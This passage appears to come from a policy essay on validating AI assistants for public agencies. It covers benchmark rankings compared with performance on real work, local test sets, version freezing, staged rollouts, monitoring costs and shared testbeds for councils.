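*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on another round in November. None of the six models met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts.

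The ranking differs from the one in the Google study, where GPT-6.2 Astra came first on the strict measure and Fable 5.2 ninth. A buyer who used the Google ranking to choose a model for work like Epoch's would have picked the worse of the two. Neither ranking is wrong, because answering a short question about a picture has little in common with planning a research project.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons why benchmarks overstate how much work a model can do. Benchmarks tend to consist of tasks that are easy to grade, they often compare models with earlier models rather than with people, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them. Epoch's tasks also require a model to find the relevant background and use tools, as an employee would.

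Epoch's tests cover only a few tasks at one research organisation, whose standards may be higher than those of a benefits office, or just different. An agency would benefit more from copying Epoch's method than from using its scores. It could give candidate models ten pieces of last month's work and ask the managers who normally review that work to grade the results.

### Remedies and what they cost

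An agency can begin by writing down which uses its evidence covers. The benefits office might state that its results apply to typed English questions about housing benefit from trained staff, using a named version of the model at high effort. NIST's Patrick Grother similarly limits his claims about face recognition to images within a "capture envelope". Writing down these limits takes perhaps a day and makes it obvious when someone proposes an untested use.

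Documenting the conditions a test covered does not stop people from using the system outside them. In field trials, face recognition systems have had to process whatever the camera captured, and a claimant will ask an assistant about flood relief without checking whether its tests covered the topic. The office can add a filter that sends unfamiliar questions to a person, but it must then pay for that person's time, and the filter will sometimes divert questions the assistant could have answered.

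Local test sets take more work but provide the error rates needed for reweighting. To measure accuracy of about 80% on one type of case to within five percentage points, the office needs roughly 250 cases of that type. At five minutes an answer, a specialist would take about 21 hours to mark them, and ten types would take over 200 hours.

Most testers in Singapore's assurance pilot needed data specific to their application, which is good evidence that preparing such data is worth the time. But ARIA's script shows that writing some prompts about the right subject may not be enough. A random sample of past questions is safer than an engineer's guesses about what people will ask.

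NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is a draft guide to building customised assessments of this kind. It may save an agency some design work, but the agency still has to find the test cases and mark the answers.

#### Controlling when the system changes

If an agency keeps using the model version it tested, an update can't invalidate the results. The agency can require this in the supplier's contract. Running its own copy gives stronger protection, but the agency then has to pay for computers and staff and can choose only from models whose parameters are available.

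The main drawback of freezing a model is that the agency misses later improvements. An office that had stayed on Claude Fable 5.1, for example, would have missed the large gain in version 5.2. Freezing the model also achieves little if the agency keeps rewriting its instructions. The agency should record the instructions, search tool, filters and reasoning effort along with the model version, and treat them as one system.

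A staged rollout limits the harm from problems that the tests missed. Suppose a national service answers 10,000 questions a day and sends 2% of them to a new version for five days. If 4% of the new version's answers are seriously wrong, 40 people receive one during the trial, compared with 2,000 if the service had switched everyone at once. Specialists who checked 400 of the 1,000 trial answers would expect to find 16 serious errors, more than enough to stop the rollout.

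In this example, the trial requires about 33 hours of marking, a five-day delay and the money to run two versions. Britain held GOV.UK Chat back after its first pilot, which is evidence that a staged release can prevent a premature launch.

People who take part in an early stage may differ from those who come later. Volunteers are often keener and more comfortable with technology. A service replacing one version with another can avoid this bias by assigning users at random to the old or new version.

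#### Watching for change

Monitoring has to continue after the rollout, and some of it takes much less work than marking answers. If the share of hard claims at the benefits office rises from 10% to 20%, the error rate should, by the formula, rise from 3.8% to 5.6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise directly, specialists would have to mark about 2,200 answers before the change and another 2,200 after it. To have the same chance of detecting the change in the mix of claims, clerks would only have to sort about 200 claims by difficulty each time.

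The office could do that every month and mark a smaller random sample of answers to check for changes within each type. It should also use complaints and satisfaction scores, but not rely on them alone, because user ratings and expert marks measure different things. In ARIA's field tests, users rated the travel and meal planners more favourably than experts did, but rated the television guide less favourably.

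Monitoring is useful only if somebody has decided what the office will do about a bad result. Boban's British framework calls for retests after changes as well as on a schedule. An agency could turn that into a list of events agreed before launch:

| Event | What to retest |
|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model | The whole local test set, and known attacks |
| Staff change the instructions, tools, filters or reasoning effort | The whole system, on the local test set |
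| A law or policy changes | Every affected question, after correcting the answer key |
| A new group of users arrives | New cases from that group |
| The share of hard cases passes an agreed limit | The expected error rate first, then the hard cases |
| A serious error or a new attack comes to light | That case and several close variants |

The last row follows from the Google study, in which a model could fail on one version of a question but succeed on similar versions. If the team fixes only the exact wording that caused a complaint, the model may still fail when the next claimant phrases the question differently.

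Six full retests a year on 250 cases would take about 125 hours of marking. The office can reduce this by having a second language model pick out the answers whose meaning has changed since the last test. If it finds 40, specialists can mark them in a little over three hours, instead of the 21 needed for all 250. They should also check a sample of the answers the model classed as unchanged.

### Whether to validate a model or a use

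If test results depend this much on the setting, agencies should arguably stop calling models validated. A certificate would instead cover a particular use, such as answering staff questions about housing benefit in one office, and would lapse when that use changed. This fits NIST's definition of validation, and it is supported by Epoch's results, in which two models with nearly the same benchmark scores were 17 points apart on one employer's work.

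In practice, agencies can't each test everything. At 200 hours each, validating the 90 high-impact uses at the Department of Veterans Affairs would take 18,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for ten people. A large department might manage that, but a town council with two technical staff could not validate even a few uses this thoroughly.

Mark Przybocki of NIST told GovCIO Media that the institute recognises the importance of both general and context-specific evaluation. Evaluators could use the formula for expected error to divide the work between the two. A shared testbed could publish error rates for each type of task at stated settings, instead of one overall score. Each agency would then work out what share of its own work each type of task makes up, and test only what the shared results left out.

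Suppose 50 councils want the same assistant for eight types of question, from parking permits to council tax. If each council marked 250 answers of each type, the work would take about 8,300 hours in total. Marking one shared set would take 167 hours. Each council could then spend about three hours sorting 200 of its own questions by type and eight hours marking 100 local answers as a check. Including the shared test, this would take about 750 hours, less than a tenth of the time needed for separate tests.

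The local check is the step councils would be most tempted to skip. If a council's reweighted error rate is 3.8%, it should expect about four mistakes in its 100 answers. Twelve mistakes would strongly suggest that something about its users, rules or software differs from the shared test, because chance alone would produce that many less than once in 1,000 checks. The council should then find the cause before launching the assistant.

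This division of labour suits assistants whose mistakes are easy to correct. An agency using a system to recommend whose benefits to stop would need a much larger test on its own cases, because 100 local answers are too few to find a rare but devastating error. This is true even if 49 other agencies have already approved the same model.
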